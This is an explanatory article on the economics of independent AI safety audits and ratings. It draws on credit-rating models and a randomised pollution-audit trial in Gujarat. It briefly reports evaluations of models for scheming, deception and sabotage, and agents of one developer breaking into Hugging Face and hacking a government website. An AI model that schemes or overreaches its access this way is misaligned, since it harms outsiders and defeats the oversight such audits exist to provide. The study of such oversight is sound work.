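# The economics and durability of independent AI safety audits and ratings

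## What AI safety audits and ratings are, and who pays for them

An AI safety audit is an examination of an AI developer's safety claims, systems or practices by an outside organisation with access to non-public information. An AI safety rating is a published grade or score that ranks AI models, or the companies that build them, on safety. The rater may or may not have inside access. Organisations that do either are called evaluators, a term that covers any outsider who tests models or reviews a company's safety work, even without issuing a formal opinion. Many are small nonprofits, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and SecureBio. Governments run a few others, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate the dedicated workforce at perhaps a few hundred full-time people at the end of 2025.

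Some proposals would have governments license or recognise private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check AI developers against set standards. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes a closely related kind of body, the private regulator. Private regulators are for-profit or non-profit organisations that compete to sell regulatory services to the companies they oversee.

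Brundage and colleagues use "audit" more strictly than most. They separate verification, which confirms a particular claim (for example, how much computing power went into training a model), from evaluation, which measures or describes a system or an organisation. A full audit in their sense does both, rigorously and with deep access. They write that most outside work so far has been measurement, partly because developers' claims are often too vague to verify.

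### What evaluators produce

The most common product is a test of a single model, usually shortly before its release. For example, SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, tested OpenAI's Astra model in four business days, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Biology tests like this measure capability, or what a model can do, while other tests measure propensity, or what it tends to do. In *Scheming research*, the evaluator Apollo Research lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming, which is the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend.

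Reviewing a developer's own risk report involves more reading than testing. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that argument with the help of non-public material. Its reviewers found that an internal survey about use of the model was weak evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people's answers to such surveys are known to be poorly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. Its reviewers would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone, and a review that reported only their agreement would have left out this more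 useful finding.

Testing and reviewing call for different skills. Buck, a Redwood Research author who writes on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes "fact generation" from "evidence analysis" and complains that papers on AI auditing, including the one by Brundage and colleagues, conflate them. He expects outsiders to produce only a small part of the facts relevant to judging risk, and the developer to report the rest. If he is right, even an excellent reviewer depends heavily on what the company measured and how honestly it reported the results.

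The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, says third parties may confirm a developer's work, test the model by independent methods, or supply expertise or labour that the developer lacks. Outsiders can easily mistake the third function for oversight. An outside laboratory hired for it is helping to build the developer's case, so its name in a release document does not mean that it has judged that case.

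An audit of the whole organisation would go further than a model test or a report review. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine information security, the company's internal use of AI systems and how managers make safety decisions, since a model can do damage without reaching the public. They wrote that no such audit yet existed in December 2025. The closest they found were early reviews, such as METR's (2025) assessment of Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk, an assessment they place on the lowest of their four "AI Assurance Levels". A closer example came in October 2026, when Anthropic gave six METR staff access comparable to an employee's and agreed not to veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios*, 2026). These staff are embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work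 inside a developer.

Organizations can publish safety scorecards without an invitation from the developers they grade. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades leading developers, mainly from public information but also from questionnaires it sends them. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the American and British government institutes and three private laboratories as outside testers of its models. A developer can improve the record it is graded on by answering the questionnaire, and a grader without inside access has few ways to check the answers.

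### Why anyone would want an outside judgement

A developer knows far more about its models than customers, insurers, regulators or the public do. It has the training records and unpublished test results, and it knows which internal warnings it overrode. It also has reasons to release quickly. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their questions or approve a model early to meet a launch date.

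Publishing everything would not close the gap. Some evidence would help attackers, and developers already withhold details of how someone might misuse a model to make biological or chemical weapons. Other evidence, such as a model's architecture, is commercially valuable, and much of the rest takes an expert to interpret. Other industries usually handle this by letting a trusted outsider see the confidential material and publish a conclusion. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult. It protects secrets, but readers who see only the conclusion must trust the auditor that the facts support it.

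Careful developers can also lose out when buyers are poorly informed. Suppose one company spends heavily on safeguards and a competitor merely says that it does. Buyers who cannot tell the two apart will not pay extra for the safeguards, so the careful company gains nothing from its spending. Economists call this adverse selection. A credible audit lets the careful company prove the difference and charge for it. Insurers have a similar difficulty, and some exclude AI-related harm from their policies because they cannot estimate it.

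The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, expects large business customers and insurers to start demanding audits even without a law. This is a forecast from the founder of an institute that exists to promote audits.

Even if he is right, such customers would pay mainly for answers about their own risks. Tomei and colleagues write the value of an AI investment to a company as

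RAV = E(X) − λ·σ(X)

where RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) the average return the company expects, σ(X) the spread of possible returns around that average, and λ the strength of the company's dislike of uncertainty. Take a bank that expects $10 million from adopting a model, with a spread of $4 million and a λ of 0.5. The investment is worth $8 million to it. If an audit removed enough doubt to halve the spread, the value would rise to $9 million, so the bank should pay up to $1 million for the audit.

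Now suppose the same model could help a stranger attack a hospital. Unless a court or regulator would make the bank pay for the attack, or the bank's reputation would suffer, that danger changes neither E(X) nor σ(X), and the bank has no financial reason to buy an audit that measures it. Economists call such a cost to outsiders an externality. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and hacked an Australian government website. Both were harmed as outsiders, not as buyers of the agents' work. Even Tomei and colleagues, who favour market mechanisms, do not claim that market forces alone can protect society. Someone other than the customer may have to pay for audits of the most serious risks.

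### Who could pay

Philanthropy and payments from AI developers currently fund evaluators. Other industries have used a wider range of payers, each with its own interests.

| Payer | Example | What the payer stands to gain |
|---|---|---|
| The developer or maker | Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories to certify their products | A pass |
| Users of the rating | Subscribers pay *Consumer Reports* for product tests | True grades on matters that affect them |
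| Insurers | US car insurers fund the crash-test ratings of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety | Fewer and more predictable claims |
| Donors | Donors fund METR's assessments of AI models | Progress on the donors' cause |
| A pooled fund | German businessmen jointly founded a boiler inspection association after an explosion in 1865 | Fewer accidents across the trade |
| The state | The British government funds the AI Security Institute | Public safety, alongside industrial and diplomatic aims |

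The boiler association inspected and insured boilers, and it grew into the first TÜV, one of the German bodies that now certify cars and medical devices. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) offer the association as a guide for AI. They want trusted outside institutions in place before a first disaster forces their creation.

In the rated-party-pays arrangement, which bond markets call issuer-pays, the company being rated both pays the auditor and chooses it. This allows rating shopping, in which the company approaches several raters and uses only the most favourable result. Payment and choice can be separated. If a levy on all developers funded the audits and an independent body assigned the auditors, the industry would still pay, but no single developer could reward a lenient auditor with more work.

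Brundage and colleagues think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention as payers, since an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. This reasoning applies only to losses the insurer has agreed to cover. They don't recommend a payment model because they see little evidence of how the alternatives perform.

An evaluator funded by donations doesn't need fees from the companies it evaluates, but its donors may still have ties to the AI industry. Brundage's institute, AVERI, had raised $7.5 million when The Decoder reported on it, and its donors included a company that insures AI risk and employees of leading AI developers. METR takes no fees from developers and can afford not to, having announced in August 2026 that it had raised funding commitments of about $71 million in six months. But developers can still withhold access to their unreleased models. NPR reported that METR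 has disclosed that its work with such models and its free use of AI companies' products give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with those companies.

### Accuracy and survival

An audit or rating is accurate to the extent that its finding matches the true state of the model or company at the time. Rating inflation occurs when grades are systematically better than the evidence supports, but grades can also be too harsh. AI Lab Watch, a public scorecard, at first marked Google down on security because the company disclosed little, and this made the scorecard less credible to some staff at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, according to Buck. Penalising silence gives companies a reason to disclose, but the grade then measures openness as well as safety. The alternative, making a best guess, rewards the companies with the most to hide.

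Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts the harm or failure it is supposed to be about. A laboratory result can be accurate and still forecast little. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative about a model outside the specific settings of the test. Forecasts also become less reliable over time because developers keep changing their systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

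Verifiability is how far the auditor can check a claim now and how far others can check it later. Anyone with the same model and questions can check a test result by rerunning the test. A statement that the chance of catastrophe is "very low" can't be checked this way, and years without a catastrophe could reflect either a small risk or luck.

Durability is whether a rating market goes on operating. It is a fact about customers and money, and accuracy does not guarantee it.

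| | Grades are accurate | Grades are inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| **The market lasts** | Customers need true grades and keep paying for them | Customers need a grade of any quality, because a rule or contract demands one |
| **The market vanishes** | Readers pass the grades around free, or developers shut out strict evaluators | A scandal exposes the grades and customers leave |

Bond rating belongs in the upper right-hand cell for the years around 2008, because the large agencies gave top grades to mortgage securities that then failed, and the agencies are still in business. AI evaluators risk ending up in the lower left-hand cell, because a developer that dislikes honest findings can refuse to give the evaluator access again.

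A market for audits can survive the collapse of one firm. Koivula and Tlaie recount that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Andersen collapsed in the scandal, but companies kept buying audits from its competitors, mostly with their own money.

Three questions decide which cell a market for AI safety audits and ratings will occupy. The first is whether the auditor has an incentive to be accurate, given who chooses it, who pays it and who can refuse it access. The second is whether anyone can tell when the auditor is wrong if the evidence is confidential and the worst harms are rare. The third is whether customers keep buying because they need accurate answers or because they need a certificate.

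## What economic models predict about raters paid by the companies they rate

Economists have studied paid raters largely through mathematical models in which a seller knows more than its buyers, a rater stands between them, and each acts in its own interest. Most of these models concern bonds. *Credit Rating Industry*, a survey by Jeon and Lovo (2013), describes an explosion of them after many top-rated mortgage securities failed in 2007 and 2008. The terms carry over to AI fairly directly. The bond issuer corresponds to an AI developer, the investor to a customer or regulator who relies on a safety grade, and default to the harm the grade was supposed to warn of.

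### Why good companies should volunteer

Asseyer and Weksler point out in *Certification Design with Common Values* that sellers often disclose their quality voluntarily by buying certificates, labels or ratings. According to an old argument that economists call unravelling, nearly all sellers will do so. Asseyer and Weksler trace the argument to work published between 1978 and 1981, including 1981 papers by Grossman and by Milgrom.

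Suppose companies' safety ranges evenly from 0 to 100 points, and buyers pay a dollar for each point they expect. If no company discloses its score, buyers expect 50 points and pay every company $50. Every company above 50 can then earn more by proving its score. Once those companies have disclosed, buyers know that the remaining ones average 25, so companies between 25 and 50 disclose too. This continues until every company except the worst has disclosed, and buyers assume that any company that stays silent has the lowest score.

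Most of the conditions that the unravelling argument needs hold only weakly in AI safety. First, proof has to be cheap. If a rating costs $10 in the invented market, companies below 20 stay silent, because a company at exactly 20 ends up with $10 whether or not it buys a rating. Second, buyers have to know that a silent company could have disclosed, but AI developers can often give an innocent reason for silence, since some test results would help attackers. Finally, buyers have to treat silence as a bad sign. Google lost points on the AI Lab Watch scorecard for disclosing little, but many customers never check what a company has disclosed. If buyers assume that an unrated company is average, unravelling stops after the first step and every company below 50 stays silent.

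More basically, unravelling requires buyers to be willing to pay for the quality in question, and they have little financial reason to pay for the safety of outsiders. Developers might therefore disclose evidence about reliability or data protection, which customers care about, and withhold evidence about harm to outsiders.

### How much a certifier reveals

The unravelling argument assumes that exact quality can be proved, but a private certifier chooses how much its certificate reveals. Lizzeri (1999) modelled that choice in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*. He found a class of markets in which a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

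In the invented market, a single certifier can earn about four times as much by certifying only that it has reviewed a company as by publishing exact scores. If it publishes scores, weak companies won't pay to reveal their weakness. At the most profitable fee, $25, only the better half of the companies buy, and the certifier earns an average of $12.50 per company in the market. Now suppose the certificate shows only that a review took place, and buyers assume the worst of any company without one. Certified companies sell for $50, the average, and uncertified ones for nothing, so every company will pay almost $50 for a certificate. Buyers learn nothing from it because good and bad companies all have the same one.

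Real labels partly fit this pattern. *Coarse Grades*, a paper on why certifiers use broad categories, gives the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which typically keeps exact test results confidential and issues a pass or fail. The voluntary Energy Star label on American home products shows only that a product met a standard, whereas the mandatory EnergyGuide label shows how much energy the product uses and what that is expected to cost. Shoppers may simply find a pass mark easier to use, but a pass mark would not have shown readers METR's criticism of Anthropic's evidence.

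*Opacity and honest certification* (2013) finds that Lizzeri's result holds even when companies can bribe the certifier, because no company has a reason to bribe a certifier that reveals nothing. The result changes when companies can choose their own quality. A certificate that every company receives gives none of them a reason to improve, so the certifier has to reveal something to create one. *Strategic certification and provision of quality* (2001) analyses this case and finds that the certifier raises quality, but not to the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed. This version describes AI developers better, because they choose how much to spend on safeguards.

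Lizzeri also showed that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In the invented market, a company scoring 90 that pays to pass as average would switch to a competitor offering exact scores. However, certifiers in models of this type commit to a disclosure rule in advance and keep to it, so a rater that can misreport its findings needs some other reason to be honest.

### When reputation is enough

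Rating agencies usually reply that they would lose their reputation if they gave false grades. In a standard version of this argument, set out by Mariano, reputation would keep ratings reliable if the rated firms did not pay for them. Economists have used several models to study whether reputation is still enough when the rated firms do pay.

In *The Credit Ratings Game*, a 2010 working paper that the *Journal of Finance* published in revised form in 2012, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro derive a simple condition from a model with a single rater. The rater posts its fee and then receives private evidence about an investment. The evidence is correct with probability e. The rater proposes a grade, and the issuer pays only if it publishes that grade, so a bad grade earns the rater nothing. Good investments never default, and bad ones default with probability p. After a default, investors learn whether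 the rater lied. If it did, they ignore its later grades, and it loses future profits worth ρ.

A rater that has seen bad evidence can collect the fee, φ, by reporting that the investment is good. The chance that the investment really is bad and then defaults is e × p. The rater therefore inflates the grade whenever

φ > e·p·ρ

Suppose a rater's evidence is right 90% of the time and a bad investment defaults 20% of the time. For each $1 million in fees, the rater needs about $5.6 million of future profit at risk to stay honest. If bad investments default only 2% of the time, the figure rises to about $56 million. Reputation is therefore a weak restraint when failures are rare, even if investors never forget a lie. An auditor judging the risk of an AI catastrophe has the same problem.

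The size of the fee depends on who reads the grade. Bolton and colleagues assume that some investors are sophisticated and see through the rater's incentives, while others are trusting and take every grade at face value. A hedge fund might be sophisticated. A pension fund manager whose pay hardly depends on returns might be trusting. Only trusting investors will pay extra for an inflated grade, and if they make up a share α of the market, the most that the rater can charge for one is

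2αV_G − V_0

Here V_G is the value per unit, above the return investors require, of an investment they believe is good, and V_0 is the same measure for an unrated investment. The 2 appears because investors buy two units of an investment they believe is good and one unit otherwise. More trusting readers increase the reward for lying but don't change the penalty. Bolton and colleagues expect the most inflation in booms, when investors check less and defaults are rarer, and they cite early studies of mortgage ratings that are consistent with this. They also expect raters to be more lenient with large or frequent clients.

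In this model, more accurate testing has no clear effect on a rater's incentive to lie. It makes a good grade more valuable to trusting readers, which raises the fee the rater can charge, but it also makes a lie more likely to be discovered. Better AI evaluations could therefore make a dishonest evaluator's grades more profitable, at least for a time.

Bolton and colleagues mostly treat the value of a reputation as fixed. In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) model a monopoly rater whose reputation changes with its record. The rater can go through cycles in which it reports accurately until investors trust it, then uses that trust to sell inflated grades. The temptation grows with the share of its business that comes from complex products. In their analysis, concern for reputation keeps the rater honest only if enough of its income comes from other sources. A firm that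 audits only frontier AI models has no such income. The cycles also make a good record less reassuring than it seems, since a trusted rater can earn the most from a false grade. Mathis and colleagues recommend a "platform-pays" arrangement, in which a trading platform hires the rater and the issuer has no say in the choice.

A rater's incentive to inflate ratings also depends on how much it values future profits. In a two-period version of their model, Bolton and colleagues find that a rater always inflates in the last period, when it has no reputation left to protect. In the first period, it inflates if it values next period's profits less than this period's. An evaluator that expects to close or leave the field soon is in a similar position.

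Cole and Cooley are more favourable in *Rating Agencies*. In their model, reputation ensures that ratings reflect sound assessments even though issuers pay for them. Some distortion remains because issuers need not reveal the ratings they buy, and Cole and Cooley also point to the role of regulators who rely on ratings. Each side's conclusion follows from its assumptions, so which is right depends on how much a real rater would lose by issuing unsound ratings, and how soon.

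### Shopping and competition

Published grades can be too high even if every rater is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*, model agencies that each give an unbiased forecast of an asset's value, and issuers who collect several forecasts and publish the most favourable. This shopping gains the issuer little unless the asset is complex enough for the forecasts to differ substantially.

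Suppose two honest raters examine a company whose true score is 60, and the company publishes only the higher score. If each rater is equally likely to come out 2 points too high or 2 points too low, the published score will average 61, which hardly justifies the price of a second rating. If the errors are 20 points instead, it will average 70 with two raters and 75 with three. An inspector who checked any one rater's work would find no bias, because the bias comes from choosing which score to publish.

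Skreta and Veldkamp use this to explain when bond ratings became inflated. Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, but the upward bias appeared only recently, so payment by issuers cannot be the whole explanation. Skreta and Veldkamp identify rising complexity as the trigger. AI models are complex in this sense if competent evaluators can examine the same model and disagree.

Bolton and colleagues add investors who take ratings at face value. They find that when raters report truthfully, the market creates more value with one rater than with two. A second rating contains extra information, but the issuer publishes it only if it is favourable. If each rater is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a bad investment has a 10% chance of getting a good grade from a single rater and a 19% chance of getting at least one from two. Trusting investors, unlike sophisticated ones,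 don't notice that a grade is missing.

In the model, when raters lie, two do as much damage as one, and the market would create more value with none. Two truthful raters are still better than one that lies, but competition can bring about that improvement only where few investors are trusting. Otherwise, the reward for lying is too high whether there is one rater or two.

In Lizzeri's model, certifiers disclose more under competition because they stick to their disclosure rules and buyers understand what those rules imply. If either condition fails, extra raters may just give companies more places to look for a good grade. But Bolton and colleagues report that Faure-Grimaud, Peyrache and Quesada (2006) found, in a model of corporate governance ratings, that competition can reduce disclosure even when raters are truthful and investors are fully rational.

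A company can also change what it submits. In bond markets, an issuer can split a weak investment into a senior part, which is paid first, and a junior part, which absorbs the first losses. Bolton and colleagues model an issuer that makes the senior part just safe enough for a good grade, sells it, and keeps the junior part. The investment as a whole is no safer, and trusting investors overpay for the senior part. An AI developer could similarly submit the restricted public version of a model for rating while its own staff use an unrestricted version.

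In the model, a fee that does not depend on the grade removes the rater's reason to inflate it. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, reached an agreement with the three largest credit rating agencies under which issuers would pay for the initial analysis up front. An issuer could still keep a bad grade unpublished, so Bolton and colleagues also want agencies to publish every rating that an issuer commissions. They warn that a rater that has already been paid may do careless work, so someone needs to oversee its methods, and that an issuer that expects to come back next year can still reward leniency then. Requiring every issuer to buy ratings from both agencies in the model would also remove the incentive to lie, because an agency could not lose the sale by giving a low grade.

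### Rules that rely on ratings

In the models with trusting investors, inflating ratings is profitable because those investors believe the ratings. *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) shows that inflation can be profitable even when nobody believes them, because regulators also use bond ratings, for example to decide how much capital a bank must hold against the bonds it owns. A bank may therefore want a highly rated bond for its regulatory treatment, regardless of what the rating reveals about risk.

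Suppose that 40 of 100 bonds are good, that proof of quality adds $5 to the price of a good bond, and that a top grade adds a further b dollars to the price of any bond because the buyer can hold less capital. A rater that sorts the bonds honestly can collect up to 40 × (5 + b). If it gives all 100 the top grade, investors will realise that the grade contains no information but still pay for the regulatory benefit, so the rater can collect 100 × b. Once b exceeds about $3.33, the rater earns more by giving every bond the top grade, even before counting what it saves by not examining them.

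In their full model, Opp and colleagues find that a rule favouring highly rated securities always increases the volume of those securities. The rule can make ratings more or less accurate, depending on the mix of good and bad issuers, the complexity of the assets and issuers' other options. But if the regulatory advantage is large enough, the agency stops gathering information and just helps its clients get around the rule. Their 2010 summary describes the model as a rational expectations framework, meaning investors understand the agency's incentives and are not systematically fooled.

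A law that gave AI developers a licence, or protection from lawsuits, in exchange for a safety certificate would guarantee demand for certificates, so the market could plausibly last even if the certificates were inaccurate. The more valuable the legal benefit, the less developers would need anyone to believe the certificate. Warning the public about lenient auditors would not help much, because the price of a certificate would no longer depend on public opinion. Keeping certificates accurate would require either checking the auditors directly or keeping the legal benefit small.

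### A threshold for honesty

A simple calculation brings several of these effects together. It is the author's own illustration and comes from none of the papers above. An auditor has n clients, each worth the same amount. If it gives a client an honest bad report, it loses that client with probability q. If it gives a false good report, outsiders expose it with probability d, and it then loses every client. Counting each client as one unit of income, honesty costs q on average and lying costs d × n. Honesty pays if

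d ≥ q/n

If a bad report drives the client away half the time (q = 0.5), an auditor with 100 clients profits from honesty as long as outsiders would expose at least 0.5% of false reports. That threshold rises to 10% for an auditor with five clients, and to 50% for an auditor with one, because it has only that client to lose.

Exposure deters an auditor less when it is delayed. If it comes T years late, and the auditor values income a year from now at a fraction δ of income today, the threshold rises to q/(nδ^T). For five clients, a five-year delay and δ = 0.9, the threshold is about 17%.

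Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, so n is small for any auditor that specialises in them. A false report about catastrophic risk may also be unlikely to be exposed, because the harm has to occur and someone then has to show that the auditor knew better. If the harm has a 10% chance of occurring and investigators then have a 25% chance of proving the auditor's fault, d is 2.5%, well below the threshold for five clients. The same auditor might have more reason to be honest about a simple measurement that anyone with the model could reproduce than about an overall judgement of risk.

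These conclusions depend on the assumptions, some of which are easy to change. Each case in the table starts from five clients, with q = 0.5 and no delay.

| Change to the example | Condition for honesty | Required chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| None | d ≥ q/n | 10% |
| The auditor has other income worth 15 more clients, and exposure would end it | d ≥ q/(n + 15) | 2.5% |
| One client also buys consulting worth as much as its audit | d ≥ 2q/(n + 1) for that client | About 17% |
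| Sceptical users make a good report less valuable, so q falls to 0.1 | d ≥ q/n | 2% |
| Exposure costs the auditor only a fifth of its clients | d ≥ q/(0.2n) | 50% |

Other income helps keep an auditor honest only if a scandal would put that income at risk. A large accounting firm that audited AI developers as a sideline would be risking its whole business, so it should be harder to corrupt than a specialist. If the other income would survive a scandal, the threshold stays at 10%. Consulting for the audited company makes an auditor easier to corrupt, as with Arthur Andersen and Enron, because offending one client could lose it two fees. Donations can work in either direction. METR would lose no fees by publishing a critical report, but it might lose access to a developer's models. That would threaten its funding if its donors mainly pay for work that needs such access, but METR also has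 a financial reason to be honest if donors would stop giving to an evaluator that had misled them.

Scepticism works by lowering q. A developer has little reason to leave a strict auditor for a lenient one if its customers disregard lenient grades. This depends on customers being able to tell the two auditors apart. If they distrust all auditors equally, a good report from any of them is worth nothing, and the market may collapse because developers stop paying for audits. Scepticism also has little effect if the law requires developers to have the certificate.

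The last row of the table describes a real possibility, because customers may stay with a discredited auditor if they have few alternatives, and small markets tend to offer few. Bolton and colleagues cite the collapse of Arthur Andersen as an example of severe punishment, but note that nothing similar had happened to the rating agencies after the 2008 crisis. If an exposed auditor lost only a tenth of its business from its five clients, it would have reason to be honest only if exposure were certain. If it lost any less, lying would be profitable even with certain exposure.

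Legal liability could make up for a weak market response. A fine worth 20 clients would lower the threshold to 2%, although a small auditor might not be able to pay it. Bolton and colleagues observe that American rating agencies had won most lawsuits against them, partly by arguing that ratings are free speech.

The rule for choosing auditors affects q more directly than anything else in the example. If the developer cannot dismiss its auditor, the auditor loses no work by giving an unfavorable report, so q is zero. Even a slight chance of exposure then makes honesty the better choice.

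### The size of the effects

Models like these show which way an incentive pushes and under what conditions, but not how strongly it pushes in practice. Bolton and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to measure the share of trusting investors, the profit from an inflated grade and the chance of getting caught, so they use booms as a rough stand-in for all three. When a model contains opposing effects, as with more accurate testing, even finding the direction requires measurements.

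The model is also simpler than real audits. Bolton and colleagues allow only two grades and no later revisions. They assume that investors can tell perfectly, after a default, whether the rater lied, and call this "somewhat extreme". This assumption is even less realistic for AI, where an auditor can often blame an honest mistake or a change that the developer made after the audit. If investors could not always detect a lie, raters would expect a smaller penalty and inflate ratings more.

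The models also omit a motive that favours honest ratings. Their raters care only about money, while some real evaluators chose the work because they worry about AI risk. That worry may be why METR published its criticism of Anthropic's evidence, but a single review cannot show how often evaluators put their conscience ahead of financial incentives, or whether they would still do so in a larger industry with investors and sales targets.

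The choice of q = 0.5 was arbitrary. If developers left only one strict auditor in 20, q would be 0.05, and a 1% chance of exposure would be enough to keep an auditor with five clients honest. Whether payment by the rated party is a serious or minor problem depends on values like these, which have to be measured in real markets.

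## Experiments that changed how auditors were chosen and paid

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an outside audit every year. Originally, the factories hired and paid the auditors. In 2009 and 2010 four economists and the state's pollution regulator changed those terms for a randomly chosen half of the factories in two regions and kept them the same for the other half. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), who report the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, knew of no earlier reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

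### The old system

An auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. A plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

The rules for auditors looked strict. Team members needed degrees in specified subjects, and the board recertified each team every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor for filing an inaccurate report.

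Even so, the plants, the auditors and the board all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, and some reports were said to sell for as little as $200. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. The board gave the reports little more than a formal review. Industry then sued to have the audits abolished because the board was not following them up, and lost.

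### What the trial changed

The sample was 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. The 240 control plants stayed under the old system. For the 233 treatment plants, the new system worked as follows:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat $900 per plant, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
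3. Staff from engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again. They took the same pollutants at the same spot, typically ten days after the auditor. Duflo and colleagues call these second visits backchecks. Auditors knew the odds of a backcheck, but the visits were unannounced.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 per plant, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, which kept the average at $900.

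The colleges were certified only for a different class of plant, so they did not compete with the auditors they checked. In the earlier threshold for honesty, random assignment lowers q, the chance that an auditor loses a client over an honest bad report, and backchecks raise d, the chance of exposure.

### How the researchers found false readings

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of control plants without warning the auditors, whose pay did not depend on the results. This gave the researchers two readings of the same pollutant from the same pipe or chimney, for plants under both systems. A single mismatch proves little because emissions vary from day to day, but that variation would not push hundreds of readings in the same direction.

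| | Auditors | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the legal limit, old system | 73% | 19% |
| Particulate readings just below the legal limit, new system | 39% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants within the limit, old system | about 85% | 56% |
| Readings of all pollutants within the limit, new system | about 67% | about 62% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, whereas the colleges found that 59% did. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had, so the old system hid the cleanest plants as well as the dirtiest. Inventing a reading just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it) apparently cost auditors less than documenting a very low one.

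The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the remaining cluster of particulate readings just below the limit suggests that some continued.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year. Duflo and colleagues found that, within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at treatment plants than at control plants. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

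### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 of the plants. To combine pollutants with different units, they expressed each in standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings spread around their average. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at treatment plants than at control plants. Part of this gap comes from a few control plants with extreme readings, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to believe those readings were real. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the economists' own research network, reports a 28% fall in air and water pollutants. In the original paper, nearly all of the fall is in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution is too small to distinguish from chance.

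The dirtiest plants made almost all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The board's penalties probably explain this. The board rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for slightly exceeding a limit, but it did so more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit. Plants facing only a warning letter had little reason to spend money on cleaner equipment.

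A later trial in Surat also shows how much consequences matter. According to J-PAL, it covered 344 factories that already had devices sending live emissions readings to the regulator. Half, chosen at random, joined a market for trading pollution permits and emitted 20 to 30% less than the other half. Both groups had the monitors, so better measurement alone cannot explain the difference.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the audit reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. Their estimate is based mostly on uncertain figures for the harm from pollution.

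### Which part did the work

Every plant in the treatment group got all the changes at once, so the trial cannot separate the effects of random assignment, pooled pay and backchecks. The sample was too small to test each one alone. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some parts would work alone. Without backchecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent readings. A lenient auditor would still attract clients if auditors were not randomly assigned, even with some risk of a backcheck.

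The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it started a year late. Reported pollution at treatment plants had been drifting down, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no such jump in the control group. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more accurate, but something else could have changed at the same time. There is weaker evidence that backchecks helped, as auditors in the old system reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently had a surprise backcheck.

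### What the state did afterwards

Gujarat slowly adopted most of the package. According to 3ie (2019), a nonprofit that supported the trial, the board approved the changes in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015. The new rules included random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors. 3ie does not list an accuracy bonus among the changes. J-PAL reports that software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the match. Plants still pay for their audits, through the fixed fee, but no longer choose the auditor.

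The scheme lasted, but its reports may not have stayed reliable. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), examined the scheme in *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat. CAG confirmed that the board was still assigning auditors every year. But of the 26 audit reports it reviewed from 2017 to 2019, only six calculated a plant's total emissions, and five of those calculations were wrong. Some readings did not match the board's own inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. The board had not raised the missing emissions data with the auditors, and it did not publish the reports. CAG concluded that these failings defeated "the very purpose" of the scheme.

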